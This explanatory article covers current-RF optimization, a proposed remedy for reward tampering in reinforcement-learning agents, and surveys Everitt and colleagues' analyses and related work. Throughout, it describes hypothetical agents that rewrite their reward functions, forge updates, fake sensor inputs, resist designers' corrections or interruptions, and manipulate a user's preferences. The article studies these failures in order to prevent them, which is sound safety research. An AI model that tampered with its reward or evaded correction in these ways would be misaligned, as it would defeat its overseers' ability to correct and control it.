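# Current-RF optimization as a remedy for reward tampering

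## What problem is current-RF optimization meant to solve?

Current-RF optimization is a design principle meant to prevent reward tampering, in which a reinforcement-learning agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task the reward was supposed to encourage. Reinforcement-learning agents choose their actions to collect as much numerical reward as they can. "RF" stands for reward function, the rule (usually a program) that turns a description of the world's state into that reward. An agent that follows the principle judges predicted futures by its current reward function, so it should gain nothing by arranging for one that gives higher rewards later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest analysis of the principle.

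### Intended, implemented and observed reward

Reinforcement learning treats the world as a sequence of time steps. At step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$, which brings the agent a reward $R_t$, and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The probability of each possible next state $S_{t+1}$ depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. A standard agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Nobody has to tell the agent how to do its task. For example, a chess agent receives reward for winning and has to find the moves itself.

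This division of labour works only if the designer can assign rewards to states so that maximising reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues question that assumption by distinguishing three things that the textbook account treats as one. The intended reward function rewards the task the user wants done. The implemented reward function is the program running at a given time, which may differ from the intended one. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent. Both functions can be written as a fixed template $R$ completed by settings $\Theta$, with $\Theta_t$ for the settings implemented at time $t$ and $\Theta_*$ for the intended ones. In state $S_t$, the agent observes $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, while the user would have wanted it to receive $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. The standard agent maximises the first quantity, whether or not it agrees with the second.

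On paper, the reward function sits outside the world, like the rules of a board game. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that in a deployed system, a physical machine computes the reward function, and that machine can be changed. An agent that can reach the machine through a software bug, a network connection or a robot arm can alter the reward function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagined a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that rewrites the agent's own goal so that every situation scores 1. Once the agent has typed that command, chess no longer affects its score, and all it has left to do is make sure that nobody restores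 the old goal.

Designers often train reward functions from human feedback because good ones are hard to write by hand. This also lets the agent tamper with the reward function without changing the program's code, by influencing the feedback or the updates. In one hypothetical case from the 2021 analysis, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which installs a reward function that always gives the maximum reward.

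### Tampering with the function, tampering with its inputs, and gaming

The chess agent and the agent with the forged update both commit RF tampering. In Everitt and colleagues' definition, the user relies on certain conditions for the implemented reward function to match the intended one, or come to match it. Typically, these are that the agent edits neither the source code nor the feedback. RF tampering means influencing the reward function by making some of those conditions fail.

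RF-input tampering leaves the reward function intact but falsifies the information it receives about the world. For example, a self-driving car might discover a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The reward function still rewards arrival at the destination, but the position it receives is false.

Gaming in the ordinary sense requires no interference, only a badly written rule. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward without hitting obstacles because its designers want it to explore. The robot can satisfy this rule perfectly by driving in circles. The reward function is still the one the designers wrote, and the information it receives is true, but it rewards something other than the exploration they wanted.

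The borders between these cases depend partly on interpretation. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a special variety of gaming, since the function ends up rewarding something it should not. They also concede that nobody can identify RF tampering in a plain Markov decision process, where overwriting a file is just another change of state. Someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the user relied on. These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Current-RF optimization targets RF tampering; it does not improve a badly written function, and false inputs need separate treatment. Other authors use broader terms. "Reward hacking" usually covers both gaming and tampering, and "wireheading", named after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains, can mean either kind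 of tampering.

### Rocks and diamonds

The 2021 analysis carries its argument on a small gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The board holds one diamond and two rocks, which the agent pushes by walking into them, and a goal area in the top right corner. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Two further tiles, in the bottom left corner, hold the settings of the reward function, one for diamonds and one for rocks, and at every step the agent observes the reward

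$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Each setting is either $-1$ or $+1$, and it flips whenever the agent stands on its tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the settings return to their intended values, $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The implemented reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The agent begins with a wall on its right and the user tile directly below, so it can either walk over the user tile and receive the correction or step left and avoid it. The user relies on the agent not to walk around the user tile or step on the parameter tiles.

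Suppose the goal area contains one diamond and one rock. Their rewards cancel under both the initial and the intended settings, and the agent observes 0 under the initial ones. A single visit to the diamond tile changes the diamond's reward from $-1$ to $+1$, and the same two objects then yield an observed reward of 2 at every step. The optimal standard agent therefore sets both parameters to $+1$ and gathers both rocks and diamonds. Under the intended reward function, the diamond and rock together are still worth 0, while the diamond alone would be worth 1.

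*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes an earlier version of the puzzle with different rules. The agent changes the reward function by pushing words around the board. The function correctly rewards diamonds at the start, but the standard agent switches it to reward rocks because they are more plentiful. An agent that kept its first reward function would do well on that board but would keep collecting rocks on the 2021 board. A well-designed agent therefore has to avoid tampering with the function and also let the user correct it.

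### Reading the motive off a diagram

Arithmetic is enough to settle the question for one gridworld, but Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to reason about whole classes of agents and environments. These are graphs in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so following them forward from any action shows what it might influence.

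For a world with a changeable reward function, the diagram has an arrow into each reward $R_t$ from the state $S_t$ and another from the implemented settings $\Theta_t$. The agent's first action $A_1$ has arrows to the next state and to the next settings. Two routes therefore lead from the first action to the second reward:

- $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. The agent pushes a diamond towards the goal, the state improves, and the reward rises with it. This is the route the user wants.
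- $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The agent steps on a parameter tile, the settings change, and the same arrangement of rocks and diamonds scores higher. The user gains nothing.

Longer versions of both routes reach $R_3$ and beyond. The user cares about the states and rarely about the settings for their own sake, so the designer's job is to keep the first kind of route and remove the second.

The concept of an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues as a means, connects the routes to motives. In the causal sense used here, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises its observed reward. Both conditions require a directed path, so if none runs from any of the agent's decisions through a given node to a reward, influencing that node cannot be an instrumental goal, regardless of the specific probabilities and rewards.

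An arrow in the diagram means that one thing *can* depend on another, but the actual probabilities may not include that dependence. The route through $\Theta_2$ therefore does not prove that an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper. For example, if the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the route is still in the diagram, but no change to the settings could earn the agent more. For this reason, Claim 1 of the 2021 analysis is only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. Showing that a particular agent has one requires numbers, which the gridworld supplies.

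The asymmetry is convenient for a safety argument, since a designer hopes to establish that a motive is absent. A result based on missing paths also holds however capable the agent becomes, because it concerns what would in fact bring reward, not what the agent is clever enough to discover. But the guarantee depends on the diagram being right, and it no longer holds if the modeller left out a causal link that exists in the real world.

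### The remedy and its ancestry

The remedy is to have the agent predict the states each plan would lead to and score them all with its current reward function, regardless of which reward function will be in place when those states occur.

Everitt and his coauthors named this idea but did not invent it, and they credit Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) with perhaps the first encounter with the problem. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will bring more utility than leaving the code alone. (Utility in this older literature corresponds to reward.) Schmidhuber mentions that the machine could change even its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to its current one.

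That rule protects only what the present goal refers to. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of the reward signals the machine receives, and an agent can serve that goal by faking the signals. Ring and Orseau modelled this with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and they note in a footnote that being a Gödel machine would not stop an agent from using it. In a companion paper from 2011, they studied agents that choose their own next program. Such an agent could turn itself into something that no longer pursues its goal.

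Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning in the real world produces agents whose goal is reward itself, and that this goal does not match human goals. He proposed instead the observation-utility maximiser, which applies its own utility function to what it observes, whereas a standard agent tries to predict a signal from a black box. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe the effect of this change as striking. They write that an advanced reinforcement learner works against each attempt to stop it from seizing its reward, but that the problem vanishes with observation-utility agents. They add that it is still difficult to specify how such an agent should learn its utility function without creating other problems.

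In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had the agent compute utility from a learned model of its environment, and proved that a self-modifying agent will not choose to change its utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues strengthened the result in 2016 for agents that foresee the effects of modifying themselves and judge the future by their current utility function. They proved that essentially all of the best courses of action available to such agents avoid self-modification, whereas Hibbard had shown only that one of the best does.

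By 2021 the central idea was well over a decade old, but it was scattered across papers that used different formalisms. Everitt and colleagues complained that it had not always been clear which safety property a given method provides, or on what assumptions. They restated the methods in a common formalism, causal influence diagrams, where each assumption appears as a missing arrow. They also divided current-RF agents into two kinds, according to whether the agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later behaviour.

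A more obvious response to tampering is to protect the reward function by isolating the machine that computes it or encrypting the program. Everitt and colleagues expected such defences to fail eventually, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them, and more capable agents are more likely to succeed. An agent with no motive to tamper would not look for a way around them. The expectation that these defences will fail is a forecast about very capable agents, not a measured result, and designers can still use them alongside current-RF optimization.

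Another option is to add a penalty for self-modification to the agent's goal, which would outweigh the motive to self-modify without removing it. The 2016 analysis found this unnecessary and awkward. Some modifications are harmless or useful, such as a rewrite that speeds up the agent's computations and leaves its behaviour essentially the same, and it may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only those.

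## How does using the present reward function change the agent's motives?

Current-RF optimization changes a single subscript in the agent's objective. At step $k$, a standard agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

while a current-RF agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

In both sums, $k$ is the present step, $m$ is the last step at which the agent can collect reward, and $t$ runs over the future steps. As before, $S_t$ is the state of the world and $R$ is the template that the settings complete. The standard sum scores each future state with $\Theta_t$, the settings in force at that step, so the agent can raise the total by changing those settings. The current-RF sum scores every future state with $\Theta_k$, the settings in force now.

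The agent cannot influence the reward function's settings, $\Theta_k$, because they are already in place when it chooses its action $A_k$. A different $\Theta_k$ might have given it a higher total reward, but as Everitt and colleagues point out, any wish to change $\Theta_k$ is harmless because the agent can no longer act on it. At the next step, the agent reads the settings again and makes a new plan with $\Theta_{k+1}$.

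An agent that optimizes its current reward function has to score states that have not happened. Everitt and colleagues add, in their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, that such an agent is easiest to build when it has access to the parameters of its reward function.

### Later actions follow later reward functions

Under the new objective, changing the reward function's settings no longer directly raises the reward that the agent at step 1 is optimizing. It may still do so indirectly, because a plan made at step 1 relies on actions at later steps, and the agent will choose those with the reward function it has by then. For example, an agent whose function rewards rocks might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area. If the function then changes to reward diamonds, the agent will clear the rocks out to make room. This reversal is called time-inconsistency (TI).

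The objective does not specify whether the agent should take such reversals into account when it plans. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs. A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has at the time. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions. Both score the predicted states with $\Theta_k$, but they predict different states because they make different assumptions about their later actions.

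### The TI-considering agent

The diagram for a TI-considering agent treats the agent at each step as a separate decision-maker. The agent at step 1 chooses $A_1$ to maximise rewards computed with $\Theta_1$, and the agent at step 2 chooses $A_2$ to maximise rewards computed with $\Theta_2$. If $R_3^1$ stands for the reward that the step-1 function assigns to the state at step 3, the diagram contains the path

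$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1.$$

The agent's first action affects the reward function's settings at step 2, and those settings determine what the agent then tries to achieve. Its second action shapes the next state, which the step-1 reward function scores. The agent at step 2 will continue the plan if the settings stay the same, but may work against it if they change. The agent at step 1 may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its reward function. Stephen Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals because they are more likely to achieve a goal if their future selves still pursue it.

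The algorithm uses backward induction, which solves a problem by working backward from its end. It needs a model that predicts both future settings and future states.

1. Start with the last decision. For every possible state and every possible combination of settings, find the action that those settings score highest.
2. Go back one step. For each state $s_k$, settings $\theta_k$ and action $a_k$, predict what would follow if all later actions were the ones already worked out, and add up the rewards according to $\theta_k$.
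3. Record the best action for each state and settings, and repeat until the calculation reaches the present. Then take the action recorded for the actual state and settings.

The quantity computed in the second step is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(S_{k+1};\theta_k)+R(S_{k+2};\theta_k)+\cdots+R(S_m;\theta_k)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value if the agent takes action $a_k$ in state $s_k$ and then makes the later choices already worked out. Those choices may serve other settings, but $\theta_k$ scores their results.

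### The TI-ignoring agent

The diagram for a TI-ignoring agent has only one decision-maker, which uses $\Theta_1$ to choose both $A_1$ and an imagined $A_2$. The later settings $\Theta_2$ have no arrow to the imagined action, so no path leads through them to a reward computed with $\Theta_1$. The agent at step 1 therefore has nothing to gain from changing or protecting $\Theta_2$.

This agent's algorithm is simpler because it never has to predict future settings. For every policy (a rule that assigns actions to states), it predicts the resulting states and adds up their rewards under the present settings. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest total. At the next step it reads the settings again and repeats the process, so it drops the old plan if they have changed.

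The idea comes from research on interrupting robots. *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. The paper proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change imposed on the robot's behaviour, not as part of its task. The robot should then learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

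They also give an example of an agent that does take interruptions into account. The agent can get a reward of 1 per step by moving back and forth between two states, or 0.9 per step by staying in the first. In the second state, an interruption forces it to take a step that gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5 (each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's), moving back and forth is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions happen at least half the time, it is worth at most 1.75, while staying put is worth 1.8. The agent therefore avoids the state where people can interrupt it, much as a TI-considering agent avoids a correction.

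### A worked illustration

The following illustration uses invented numbers on a board like the one with rocks and diamonds. The present function pays $+1$ for each rock in the goal area and $-1$ for each diamond, while the user intends the opposite. There are two rocks and one diamond, and they pay at every step once they are in the goal area. The agent can take one of three routes, and the number of paying steps depends only on the route:

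- Route A crosses the user tile, which corrects the function, and leaves 10 paying steps.
- Route B goes around the user, keeps the function as it is, and leaves 8 paying steps.
- Route C goes around the user and flips the diamond setting to $+1$, so that rocks and diamonds both pay. It also leaves 8 paying steps.

Each agent's score for a route depends on which objects it expects to gather and which function it uses to value them.

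| Route | Standard agent | TI-ignoring agent | TI-considering agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One diamond at $+1$: $1\times10=10$ | Two rocks at $+1$: $2\times10=20$ | One diamond at $-1$: $-1\times10=-10$ |
| B | Two rocks at $+1$: $2\times8=16$ | Two rocks at $+1$: $2\times8=16$ | Two rocks at $+1$: $2\times8=16$ |
| C | Two rocks and a diamond at $+1$: $3\times8=24$ | Two rocks at $+1$: $2\times8=16$ | Two rocks at $+1$, a diamond at $-1$: $1\times8=8$ |

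The standard agent chooses route C and tampers, because it values the objects with the altered function. The TI-considering agent gains nothing from that alteration. It foresees that after route C it would also gather the diamond, which is a loss under its present function. Route A would be even worse, because the corrected function would lead it to gather only the diamond. It therefore chooses route B, avoids the correction and gathers rocks.

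The TI-ignoring agent chooses route A because it expects to gather rocks for 10 steps. But when it reaches the user tile, the settings change, and the agent makes a new plan and gathers the diamond. Under the intended function, route A is worth 10, route B $-16$ and route C $-8$, so the TI-ignoring agent does best even though its forecast was wrong. Everitt and colleagues report the same behaviour for optimal agents on their own board. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

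However, the TI-ignoring agent crosses the user tile only because that is the quickest way to the rocks, not because it seeks correction. If the detour left 11 rewarded steps instead of 8, route B would score 22, and the agent would go around the user without any motive to avoid correction. Routes B and C also tie at 16, so if route A were blocked, the agent would have no reason to prefer leaving the diamond setting alone to flipping it.

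### The assumptions behind the two claims

Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows missing from the diagrams:

1. The reward function is *private*. Its settings cannot directly affect the state of the world.
2. The reward function is *uninformative*. Once the agent knows the present state and its action, the settings reveal nothing more about the next state.
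3. The reward function is *state-based*. The reward for a step depends on the state at that step, not on the settings in force then.

Claim 2 of the 2021 analysis needs all three assumptions. Under them, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The function counts as preserved if any later behaviour that is optimal under the new settings is also optimal under the present ones. The agent can therefore accept a change that doesn't affect how well it serves its present function.

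A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the private and state-based assumptions hold (Claim 3). The uninformative assumption is not needed because the agent plans as if it would never observe its future settings, so it cannot plan to learn from them.

Real systems can break these assumptions. If the reward function is not private, the agent may want to change it to convince others who can read it that the agent will cooperate. If the settings carry information, a TI-considering agent may alter them to try to learn something useful from the user's reaction. A function that rewarded the agent for having a particular setting would not be state-based, and would give both kinds of agent a direct reason to install that setting. Everitt and colleagues accept that many applications will not fully meet the assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how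 much each violation matters.

### The 2016 theorems

Five years earlier, Everitt and colleagues had studied the same choice in a model where the agent can modify itself in any way at any step. Each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the agent's next policy or utility function. The utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 reduces the weight of later steps. They compared three agents:

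- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with the utility functions it will have then, like the standard agent above. Theorem 14 shows that its best policy is to install a function that gives every situation a value of 1. This earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible total, whatever else the agent does. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to go on collecting that value.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will continue, like a TI-ignoring agent. Theorem 15 shows that it gives the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself.
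- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have. This is the TI-considering agent under an earlier name. By Theorem 16, if it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function.

The proof of Theorem 16 goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and could now adopt a policy that would choose a worse action after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so adopting that policy has lower expected utility than keeping the original one. An optimal agent therefore rejects it, and the same argument applies at the next step. The theorem covers only the situations the agent actually reaches.

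In the earlier chess example, a realistic agent that could rewrite its own goal would leave it alone, because otherwise its future self would have no reason to win at chess. The theorem also distinguishes between the agents better than Hibbard's weaker result, which holds for ignorant agents too.

The 2016 analysis concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. An ignorant agent does not anticipate them, so it is indifferent to self-modification and might damage itself by accident. In one of the paper's examples, a Mars rover modifies itself by driving into a rock and damaging its computer. An ignorant rover would plan the rest of its journey as if the computer still worked.

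Theorem 16 also requires the agent to optimise perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents whose choices may fall short of the best expected value by up to $\epsilon$. Because of discounting, a large loss in the distant future can look like a small one today, so such an agent may turn itself into a much worse one. After $t$ steps, the worst-case loss is, up to a constant factor,

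$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

For example, if $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound grows from 0.01 at the first step to 10 by step 67, all the value the agent could have obtained. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would lose this much. By contrast, they found that an agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong model of the world, or slightly wrong values, has the same worst-case loss with self-modification as without it.

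### Protection against correction

The 2016 paper favoured realistic agents because it scored every agent by its initial utility function and tacitly assumed that this function captured what the designers wanted. Under that assumption, any change to the function can only do harm. The paper did acknowledge that if the function is badly specified, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix it. If the function is supposed to change as the agent learns about human values, the agent will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns. The agent may also stop exploring its surroundings, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short term.

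By 2021, Everitt and colleagues had separated the implemented reward function from the intended one, and they no longer named a single best design. A TI-considering agent is preferable if protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it, and a TI-ignoring agent is preferable if the reverse is true. The TI-considering design therefore suits a function that its designers have good reason to trust. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the initial function is wrong, so protecting it only preserves the mistake. The TI-ignoring design is also easier to program, but its objective is hypothetical, which may limit how designers can train the agent.

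Neither design distinguishes a correction from an accident. The TI-considering agent resists both if they would change its later behaviour for the worse by its present function, and the TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to both. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to treat them differently. ("Corrigible" describes an agent that has no incentive to avoid corrections.) Hudson objects that Orseau and Armstrong's approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. The alternative has three parts:

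1. The agent can refuse, at no cost, any update that arrives through a channel its designers have designated. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing such updates.
2. The agent scores each action by what the original goal would expect from it if the agent refused updates, whether or not it actually refuses them.
3. The agent receives a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting updates. It maximises the resulting score one action at a time, so it has no stake in keeping its goal for later.

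If the user tile in the illustration were the designated channel, accepting updates would give routes A, B and C scores of $20+\delta$, $16+\delta$ and $8+\delta$. The agent would cross the user tile and accept the correction, as the TI-ignoring agent does. It would also have a reason not to flip the diamond setting. Because that change comes from outside the designated channel, the agent could not refuse it and would count its real effect on later actions.

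Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance as long as no update arrives, provided the original goal assigns no value to the agent's goals. This condition resembles the state-based assumption. The designers must also build the option to refuse and make sure that disrupting the update channel always leaves the agent worse off, because the agent has no incentive to avoid disruptions that don't. Even then, an agent could do serious damage before anyone requests an update, or block one as an unintended side effect.

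## Which failures does it leave open?

### A wrong function, faithfully pursued

Current-RF optimization removes a motive for changing the reward function but does not improve the function itself. Ring and Orseau's robot, which earns reward for moving forward, would keep driving in circles even as a current-RF agent, because its current function gives as much reward for circling as for exploring. Everitt and colleagues state that their design principles leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

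The problem gets harder when the reward function is meant to capture what a person wants, because people change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a person by a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers everything that affects how the person judges the system's behaviour. The paper compares eight possible objectives and classes a 2021 design by Everitt and colleagues as "initial reward". This objective scores every future step as the person would have judged it in their initial state, $\theta_0$, even if their views later change.

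In one toy case, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The ordinary Bob scores exposure at $-100$, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at $+100$. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best plan under this objective is to keep exposing him, and to win him back if he loses interest. In another case, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. The best plan satisfies his wish by making him a poet, which changes his preferences as a side effect, and then keeps him one even though he now scores every step at $-10$.

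A current-RF agent differs from this objective in that it rereads its reward function at every step. A TI-ignoring agent would therefore act on Derek's new judgement as soon as an update recorded it. Bob is harder to help because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, retraining on his current preferences may only confirm them. Updates are a remedy only while the person who supplies them remains a good judge. Each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behaviour.

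In practice, designers mostly fix faulty rewards as they find them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) compares this to plugging leaks by hand, and predicts that people will eventually fail to keep up with AI systems whose ability to find new leaks grows exponentially. This prediction is an extrapolation, but current-RF optimization offers no protection against such a failure, because an agent that optimizes its current reward function exploits loopholes in that function as readily as any other agent.

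### Fake diamonds

Current-RF optimization also leaves RF-input tampering possible. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another rocks-and-diamonds board. The agent sees only four tiles, to its upper right, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, so the fakes move with the agent. After four visits, every visible tile shows a diamond. The agent then walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward.

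Scoring this plan with the current reward function doesn't help, since that function also counts four diamonds. Sharing a camera with the reward function partly deters the agent, because the agent needs a clear view to find its way, but this deterrent disappears when the cameras are separate.

One solution is to let the reward function depend on the full history of actions and observations. On this board, it could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops, which delivers the diamond legitimately. According to Claim 7 of the 2021 analysis, such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. But a designer who already knew such a policy could program it directly.

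Hibbard's solution is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight and silent. He is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and watching a film would change what he sees without changing that belief. His agent works in two steps. It finds the program $q_0$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, allowing for how plausible each program was beforehand. It then averages utility over the hidden histories $z$ that the program might have gone through:

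$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

Hibbard used two examples, not a general proof, to show that an agent that knows it has taped a picture to its lens gains nothing from the picture. He also acknowledged that designers must specify the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so their descriptions may match nothing in that model.

Everitt and colleagues restate the idea with belief states, which are the agent's internal summaries of what it has learned. A belief-based reward function takes the belief state $B_t$ as its input, so the reward depends on how the agent's predictive model encodes its beliefs. For example, one model might encode 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If the agent switched models and kept its reward function, it would start pursuing the opposite outcome.

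The choice between the two kinds of current-RF agent therefore returns, this time for the predictive model:

- A TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8). It could also accept a new model if the reward function changed to match. Since further training changes the model too, the agent might resist training that would make its beliefs more accurate.
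- A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9), provided it also plans as if its later selves would not treat future models as information about the world.

Both claims assume a fixed reward function and a predictive model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. The combined design scores each policy $\pi$ by

$$V^\pi=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m}R(B_i;\theta^R_t)\;\middle|\;b_t,\theta^{PM}_t,\pi\right],$$

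where $b_t$ is the present belief state, $\theta^R_t$ the present reward settings and $\theta^{PM}_t$ the present predictive model. Neither a future reward function nor a future model can raise this score.

The design still needs a reward function that interprets belief states correctly. Otherwise the agent can game it by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues argue that a stable model makes the beliefs interpretable, at least in principle. The observations must also reveal progress on the task at some point. They do on the fake-diamond board, where the agent starts with a clear view and a fifth fake diamond wipes the lens clean. Training a model to predict future observations therefore encourages it to track the real diamonds.

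In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski describes how such a function can fail even when it reads the model perfectly. Suppose people train a system to build bridges by labelling examples. If the classifier looks at camera images, the system can fool it by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. A classifier that looks at the system's world model should reject the video, because no bridge exists. But it may learn "what people labelled as a bridge in these training examples" instead of "a bridge", since the first fits the labels at least as well. More examples can't separate the two, because people would have to label the same example both as a bridge and as not a bridge. Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary worlds that contain no labellers, which would require the system to explain its model in terms people understand.

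### Corrections the agent does not foresee

A TI-ignoring agent accepts a correction when it arrives but never plans for one. It may therefore have to clear away rocks it has just gathered. On a small board this only wastes effort, but having to reverse course could be serious where some actions can't be undone.

An agent can plan for corrections safely if it treats them as evidence about a goal that its own actions cannot alter. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties of a process that learns a reward function. The process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the expected result of the learning. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment:

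$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $h$ the agent's history and $\mu$ a possible environment. The history matters only for what it reveals about the environment.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Everitt and colleagues introduce uninfluenceable learning by requiring only that the expected result stay the same, which is the weaker property of unriggability. Their two constructions are also uninfluenceable, as Armstrong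 and colleagues note.

**Direct learning.** The agent tries to maximise the intended reward function $\Theta_*$, which it never observes, and uses data from the user to infer it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta_*\mid\text{data})\propto P(\theta_*)\,P(\text{data}\mid\theta_*).$$

On the original board, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the user is trustworthy. Under assumptions like those for current-RF agents, the only instrumental goal it can have for the data is to make them more informative about $\Theta_*$ (Claim 4).

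With a **counterfactual reward function**, the agent maximises the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. For example, if the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent can predict that the user would have installed the reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal people would have put in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. Forging the letter wouldn't tell the agent what they would have written. Here too, the only possible instrumental goal is to gain information about the counterfactual function (Claim 5).

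Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual method on a small gridworld in which an agent can ask its parents which career to pursue, and the mother's answer counts as correct. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the score. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking, because it can then treat each career as half right. It takes the money and expects 4.9, but its true score is $-0.1$. The counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9. When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father, who is closer. It expects 5.2, but its true average is 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. The experiment shows how an agent can exploit its own learning process, but it assumes that the mother is right, so it doesn't test whether designers can choose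 the right default.

Both constructions have costs that a TI-ignoring agent avoids:

- An appetite for information can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences.
- Direct learning depends heavily on the likelihood, $P(\text{data}\mid\theta_*)$, which designers have to specify because no data ever show the intended function itself. A common choice assumes that users act more or less rationally, but data that the agent has corrupted need not fit that pattern. The counterfactual method can learn what it needs if users update the function by the same stable process in the actual and the imagined world.
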